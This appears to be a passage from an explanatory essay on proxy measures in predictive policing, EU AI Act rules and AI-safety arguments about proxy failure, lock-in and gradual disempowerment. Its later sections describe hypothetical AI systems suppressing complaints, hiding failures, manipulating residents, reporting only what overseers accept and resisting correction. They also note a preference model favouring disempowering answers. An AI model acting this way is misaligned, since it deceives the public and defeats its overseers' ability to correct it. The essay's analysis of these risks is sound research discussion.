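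Evaluations in education have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite a study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect on pupils' success. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

The value of a prediction also depends on how the people who receive it respond. In one large trial, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended employment programmes for jobseekers. Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, describe a child-welfare model that was more accurate than existing practice but that caseworkers overrode more often than was justified. They recommend assessing the whole chain of decisions, and designing oversight and compensation to deal with the mistakes that imperfect tools will make.

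Measuring effects takes time and many cases. Suppose each district has about 100 burglaries a year, and System A would prevent 10 per cent of them. Comparing one district that uses it with one that does not would reveal little, because the expected difference is 10 burglaries and chance typically produces a difference of about 14. With 20 districts in each group, the expected difference is 200 and chance typically produces a difference of only about 62. Real districts also differ in other ways, so a small city would probably have to run its trial jointly with others.

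### Whether some systems are illegitimate

Some people would object to a predictive system even if a trial showed that it worked. Wang and colleagues use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool are examples, but PredPol is not, because it makes decisions about places. Their argument runs as follows:

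1. Developers justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient. A system that does not live up to these claims is not legitimate.
2. Seven flaws occur again and again in such systems and undermine the claims.
3. The flaws come from the method itself, so technical repairs cannot remove them.
4. New systems will probably have the same flaws. People should therefore presume that they are illegitimate unless the developers and the organisations using them can show otherwise.

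| Flaw | Example from *Against Predictive Optimization* |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may lead to bad decisions | Higher bail, in response to a high predicted risk of reoffending, can increase that risk |
| The target variable differs from the goal | Courts want to know about crime, but the data show arrests |
| The training data do not match the place of use | Some courts use a risk tool although violent reoffending there is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
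| Individual futures are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS produced more false alarms for Black defendants |
| People cannot easily challenge decisions | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People adapt to the system | A proposed kidney-transplant score would have discouraged patients from looking after their kidneys |

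One could reply to the first premise that a false claim is a reason to withdraw the claim, but perhaps not the system. A court could tell defendants that its risk score is a rough guide, and judges are not always accurate, fair or efficient either. Wang and colleagues can answer that the public accepted these systems because of the claims. An agency that withdraws the claims needs another justification for its system, such as evidence that its decisions have improved.

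The evidence for the second premise comes from eight systems, which Wang and colleagues chose after reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages. They found at least some evidence of all seven flaws in every system, but rated it as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw. They attribute this mainly to secrecy and a lack of research. Even where a flaw is certain, its size matters. The hospital software that predicted costs had a serious flaw, but changing the target variable greatly reduced it.

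The third premise is partly true by definition. Wang and colleagues accept that developers can study the effects of decisions, use simpler models and make decisions easier to challenge, but they say each change moves a system slightly away from predictive optimization. A court with a simple score, good evidence that using it helps and a fair appeals process would still have answered much of their criticism, whether or not the result is called predictive optimization.

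When two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score generally cannot meet both of the fairness standards in the dispute over COMPAS. This flaw follows from arithmetic, so it cannot be repaired, and it applies equally to a judge who estimates risk without software.

A better target variable would also not satisfy people who object to having their rights depend on a forecast. Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's risk of an accident. Families can no longer plan for when a child will be able to drive, and rejected applicants cannot find out why they were rejected. An age limit is arguably also a crude prediction, and it keeps careful 15-year-olds off the road, but everyone knows it in advance and can meet it by waiting.

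The conclusion about the burden of proof is the strongest part of the argument, because agencies, unlike a defendant with a high score, have the data and can run trials. But presuming that software is illegitimate can protect an untested existing practice, which was Shah's concern. Wang and colleagues allow for this by accepting that a flawed system may be legitimate if no alternative would avoid its flaws without causing other serious harm. Their suggested alternatives include published categories of need and lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard.

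They would also demand a stronger justification from public bodies, and for decisions that impose burdens or leave people no choice. Osoba and colleagues describe two sentencing tools from Virginia that show how the burdens can differ. One, from 1994, was meant to divert the lowest-risk 25 per cent of offenders from prison. The other, from 1999, identified high-risk offenders, and judges could then make the sentences of high-risk sex offenders up to three times as long. Someone wrongly rated as high-risk would lose a chance of avoiding prison under the first tool, but could spend extra years in prison under the second.

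### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act also treats predictions about people more strictly than predictions about places. Article 5 bans AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. It allows systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

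The Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national authorities received enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so enforcement can begin in any country that has set up its authority. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Whether the ban applies depends largely on the word "solely". If police in Europe visited people only because a program like Chicago's heat list had given them high scores, the ban would probably apply. If officers first looked for other evidence against each person, the case would be less clear, and a department might add a superficial review to avoid the ban.

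Predictions of a person's risk of offending that the ban doesn't cover generally count as high-risk. The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, record keeping, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, which comes close to a legal requirement to consider construct validity.

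These duties were due to apply to police systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

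Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, regardless of when technical standards are ready. The duties will generally cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the police, will eventually have to comply even without such a change.

Systems A and B would probably fall outside both the ban and the high-risk duties, because they forecast where crimes will happen and do not assess individuals. Even where the duties apply, a police force does not have to show that its software prevents crime, so the perfect forecast that prevented no burglaries could easily meet an accuracy requirement.

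### Applying these tests to Systems A and B

A city that wants a stricter test has to set its own. Purves and Jenkins (2023), in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*, describe the core goal of policing as preventing crime and disorder. They suggest asking whether an activity does this more effectively than other things the police could do. They expect police to keep using place-based software, but say that using it may be unacceptable if departments and developers cannot meet their recommendations.

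The arguments about comparison, unfinished instructions, effects and legitimacy support five conditions for using a partial measure:

| Condition | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| It does better than the best realistic alternative, according to data from outside the system | Give the list to some commanders but not others, and compare victim surveys | Let some districts keep human planning, and compare victim surveys |
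| Likely errors in the proxy would not change the decision | Plausible for burglary, but not for drug offences | The same, if residents' reports outweigh officers' discoveries |
| Someone can take account of what the measure leaves out | The commander, if she has the time and authority | Only through limits that the city sets in advance |
| People can notice mistakes and reverse them | She can ignore the list on any night | The city needs independent data and an end date |
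| Residents can challenge decisions | The commander can explain her choice | A named official must answer for each plan |

An imperfect proxy can meet the condition about errors. Suppose residents report 30 burglaries on one street and 15 on another. The first street has more burglaries unless its residents are at least twice as likely to report them. If residents reported 70 per cent of burglaries on the first street and 50 per cent on the second, the same difference as between Portland's two surveys, the ranking would still be correct. If the counts were 30 and 25, the ranking could be wrong, because at those rates the first street would have had about 43 burglaries and the second 50. System A could show such streets as a tie and leave the choice to the commander.

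System B needs another safeguard because its patrols affect its data. The city could assign 4 of its 40 daily patrols to districts at random. Over a year, these 1,460 patrols would show what officers find in places the software did not choose, and would help the city estimate whether patrols deter burglary. The city would lose some of the benefit of targeted patrols.

A city could reasonably try System A for burglary in a trial, and stop using it if victim surveys showed no improvement over a simple rule. It should not use either system to forecast drug offences from police records. It should introduce System B for burglary only after a trial has shown that patrols on the forecast streets prevent burglaries, because System B removes the commander who might notice if the patrols were not working.

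## Whether repairing proxies keeps working as AI systems decide more

When System A's list of streets does no good, a commander can ignore it while her department looks for a better measure. Christiano accepts that people can repair proxies in this way. In *What failure looks like* he argues that the repairs will eventually stop working as AI systems make more of society's decisions. He reaches this conclusion in four steps, and all of them are forecasts:

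1. Machine learning helps people reach goals they can measure over short periods much more than it helps with other goals.
2. People give AI systems proxies, which come apart from the goals as the systems get better at raising the numbers. For a while, people notice this and improve the proxies or add restrictions.
3. The whole arrangement becomes too complex for people to work out the repairs themselves. They leave this to a process of trial and error, which needs a measurable target of its own.
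4. Large attempts at correction then meet resistance from the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple targets.

In his law-enforcement example, AI systems reduce the number of complaints and raise residents' reported sense of security. He expects them to eventually do this by suppressing complaints, hiding information about police failures, and manipulating or coercing residents.

Suppose officers mistreat 1,000 residents a year and 20 per cent of them complain. Better training that prevents a tenth of the mistreatment would lower complaints from 200 to 180. A longer form that puts off half of the people who would have complained would lower them to 100, although officers would treat nobody better. A program rewarded for fewer complaints would choose the form. The city could respond with a series of repairs:

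| What the city measures | How the number can improve without better policing | Next repair |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Make complaining difficult | Ask residents how safe they feel |
| Reported sense of security | Hide news of police failures | Send inspectors to count failures |
| Failures that inspectors find | Keep the worst cases out of the files they see | Check every record the police produce |

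City staff can manage the early repairs, but they can't read every record, so they give that job to an AI system. That system needs a score too. If the score is how often the police accept its findings, it will learn to report only what the police are willing to admit.

Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and a country that slowed its use of AI would fall behind others economically and militarily.

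### Whether earlier computing is a guide

In 2019 a critic on the online forum LessWrong replied that computers had not had this effect before. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which efficiently finds the best solution to many planning problems. He used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

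The critic argued that people try a new method widely, soon find out where it fails, and stop using it there. Computers did not make people stop valuing love or justice.

One commenter answered that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, so testing it carried almost no risk. A system that acts by itself can do unexpected things before anyone notices. The vinegar was also an obvious mistake, but a fall from 200 complaints to 100 looks like a success.

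Another commenter thought Christiano's argument applied only once AI was responsible for most of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, which has no real precedent. If so, Dantzig's example does not count against the argument, but the argument is also very hard to test before AI reaches that point.

The critic also saw no sign of the problem by the end of the 2010s, although companies were already using a lot of machine learning. Commenters suggested two signs, one of which was biased software, since nobody can directly measure whether a classifier is fair. But the hospital software that used cost as a proxy for need became much less biased when its maker changed the target. That case supports the early part of Christiano's argument, in which repairs work.

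The other suggestion was social media. Clarke also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that programs rewarded for clicks learn to make people's political views more extreme, because such people click more predictably. This would be closer to what Christiano fears, since the program would be changing people to suit its measure. But Russell is describing the programs' incentives, not measuring how far anyone's views changed.

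Finally, the critic asked why measurability deserved special attention when machine learning also struggles with questions about causes and with small datasets, such as a country's economic output, which gives at most a few hundred data points. One could imagine disasters following from each of these weaknesses.

A commenter replied that deep learning would probably overcome the other limits, and that getting models to do what people mean, not what they measure, seemed the problem most likely to remain unsolved. Another reason to treat bad measures differently is that they can go unnoticed, because a model with a bad measure can get excellent test results, while one with too little data usually performs badly enough to alert its users.

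Christiano acknowledges that institutions already favoured measurable goals before machine learning. A 2026 essay, *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, similarly argues that the short-term benefits of efficiency are usually easy to see and count, while the longer-term benefits of not having to rely on others are hard to measure.

### Handing the repairs to AI systems

People might not need to make every repair themselves to stay in control. Suppose a city's automated systems each need a review every two years, and its staff can do 20 reviews a year, enough for 40 systems. If the city has 400 systems, it needs 200 reviews a year, so it has an AI reviewer do them all and its staff recheck 20 of them, chosen at random.

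If the AI reviewer wrongly approved 40 of the 200, the staff have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. If it wrongly approved two, their chance is 19 per cent. A small amount of human checking can therefore expose a reviewer that often fails, but is likely to miss occasional mistakes.

This works only if staff can recognise a mistake when they look at it. If a policing system has kept the worst cases out of the files, the staff and the AI reviewer will see the same clean record. A survey of residents might reveal the problem, unless the system has also influenced what residents know or are willing to tell an interviewer. Christiano mainly worries about this kind of problem, which extra staff would not solve.

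He makes a related point about a separate danger in his essay, AI systems that seek influence for themselves. People can suppress such behaviour only while they, or the tools they use, understand more than the systems they are checking. If AI systems surpass people, the checking must be automated, and the automated checkers face the same pressures.

Rohin Shah, in a discussion with Clarke, was more hopeful that people would understand the systems. He expected developers to train AI systems to communicate in ordinary language, and organisations to keep dividing their work into separate parts. He also thought the chance to prevent failure would come while AI was replacing individual workers, before it replaced whole institutions. Another commenter doubted that systems designed to behave like people could compete with systems trained directly to increase profit or the time users spend on a website.

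### What could keep a bad proxy in place

Even if people recognise a bad proxy, they may be unable to get rid of it. Clarke describes five mechanisms that could produce this *lock-in*:

| Mechanism | How it could block a repair | Clarke's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | A police chief who drops the software misses this year's targets | Power companies that stop burning fossil fuels lose business to those that don't |
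| Regulatory capture | People who profit from a system lobby against restrictions | Five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the EU from 2010 |
| Genuine ambiguity | The figures look good, so critics have little to point to | People disagree about whether capitalism is good in the long run |
| Dependency | Nobody still knows how to do the work without AI | Society would struggle to give up electricity, even if it did long-term harm |
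| Opposition | AI systems act against changes that would lower their scores | A system could cut funding for research into better objectives |

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) likewise argues that firms replacing workers with AI have incentives to take immediate gains that reduce long-term resilience. But dependence on AI can be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A city that relies on System C, the imagined agent with wide powers, but keeps staff trained to run the phone line without it could still stop using it.

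Shah considered dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect lock-in. The likely amount of opposition depends on what a system can do. Clarke imagines a police program that tries to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it has no reason to run a long advertising campaign to convince people that complaining is useless. A more general system could divide the public's attention or undermine its leading critics. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, expects competition to favour general systems because long-term planning brings large economic and military returns.

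Clarke supports his account with three historical cases. In one, competition, lobbying and disagreement delayed action on climate change until some of the damage was irreversible. In another, farming arguably made most people less healthy for thousands of years, but farming communities outnumbered hunter-gatherers and eventually lost the skills to go back.

His closest comparison is New Zealand, where Māori tribes traded land to the British for guns and tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because rival tribes with guns devastated those without them. In 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once they were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war.

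Shah found this case a surprisingly good fit. It shows how a series of sensible trades can end in a loss of control. But the British had long-term aims and an army, and a program that minimises today's complaints has neither, so the comparison applies mainly to much more capable systems.

Clarke calls his evidence far from decisive and suggests looking for cases in which lock-in did not happen. Los Angeles and Chicago are examples, since both abandoned their predictive policing systems, although Los Angeles took almost ten years to drop PredPol. None of these systems could resist removal, and police could still work without them, so the cases are much better evidence about System A than about System C.

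People also disagree about how bad lock-in would be. In the 2019 discussion, one commenter imagined a world in which everyone alive led a great life but had little control over the distant future. The commenter had described this to about six people interested in AI safety, all of whom instead expected daily life to be worse than it is now.

### Gradual disempowerment

Better proxies might not be enough to keep people in control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American economic output, governments depend on taxpayers, and security forces depend on staff, who can refuse orders. If AI does this work instead, people lose a source of influence that existed without anyone having to design it.

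For example, a mayor who wants to break up a lawful protest currently needs officers willing to do it, but with enough automated policing she would not need them. Kulveit and colleagues say that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system meets its specification. An accurate measure of prevented crime would therefore not solve this problem.

Their argument is a forecast, but it draws on existing examples, such as states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further and treats the loss of human control as the default outcome, even if developers succeed in making AI do what its users want.

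Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem so that people can respond. Their suggested measures include AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. These measures can fail like any other proxy. For example, a government could make its laws shorter and simpler by leaving all the details to software.

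It's also unclear exactly what such measures should capture. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, even within military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

Repairs in one area can also cause problems in another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax its profits and support everyone who has lost their wages. But people would then rely for their income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

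*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from August 2025, doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, income will go to the people who own capital. Political leaders and company heads with truthful AI advisers would hear about any threat to their own control. It therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group if AI is well aligned. It rates the disempowerment of all humans as about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

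Owning capital may not protect people for long. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) cites English landowners, who started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Most people do not regard the aristocracy's decline as bad. Matthew Barnett, replying to the paper, draws on that decline to suggest that a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. But the aristocrats lost power to other humans, so the example does not settle whether a similar shift of power to AI would be good.

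The notes also give reasons why repairs might keep working. Because the process is gradual, people could study problems as they appear and use powerful AI to help solve them. If that AI is fairly well aligned, it could help make its successors better aligned, and the improvements would compound. If it is badly misaligned, it may sabotage the work, but that would be the more familiar danger of an AI system seeking power.

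However, the notes also describe how AI could remain partly misaligned. People might prefer systems that flatter them and play down future risks, so companies would sell more of those. Better tools for correction would exist, but few people would want them. Clarke points out that slow change also has a drawback, because people may ignore warnings that arrive gradually, as many did with climate change. But warnings that arrive too fast may leave no time to act.

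In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens problems but none that slows them down. People have often organised against new technology, from English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12 to American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths, partly because their institutions differ.

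This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but resistance does not always lead to a successful repair. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks most will be poorly directed.

### Evidence from automated judges

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on how automated judges handle a related problem. The study searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. In some, Claude wrote complete romantic messages over more than 50 exchanges, and the users appeared to send them unchanged.

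The most common severe risk, distorting someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because they usually could not see what users did afterwards.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial test prompts, it sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher. Christiano makes a related distinction between persuading Bob to vote for Alice and helping him decide whether he should. An answer that makes the decision for Bob may please him more at the time than one that helps him decide.

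This is evidence that an automated judge can share the fault its users want it to correct. But it comes from one preference model, and the thumbs-up figures cover only people who chose to give feedback. Some of them may have wanted to hand over the decision.

Automation also helped to uncover the problem. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool that analyses conversations without showing researchers the private text. A person spending five minutes on each of the 1.5 million conversations would have needed about 70 years of full-time work to read them all. Better automated judges can also help with correction. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, where one model's scores stood in for human judgement, larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage from over-optimisation.

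In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know whether the models changed, users came to trust AI more, or different people started giving feedback.

Researchers would have to follow a proxy through several rounds of correction to find out whether repairs keep working when AI makes them. A city could try this with System B, which sends out patrols without a commander. An AI reviewer could adjust the crime measure in some districts while human staff adjusted it in others. After each round, the city could compare the results with a victim survey that neither the AI nor the staff had used.
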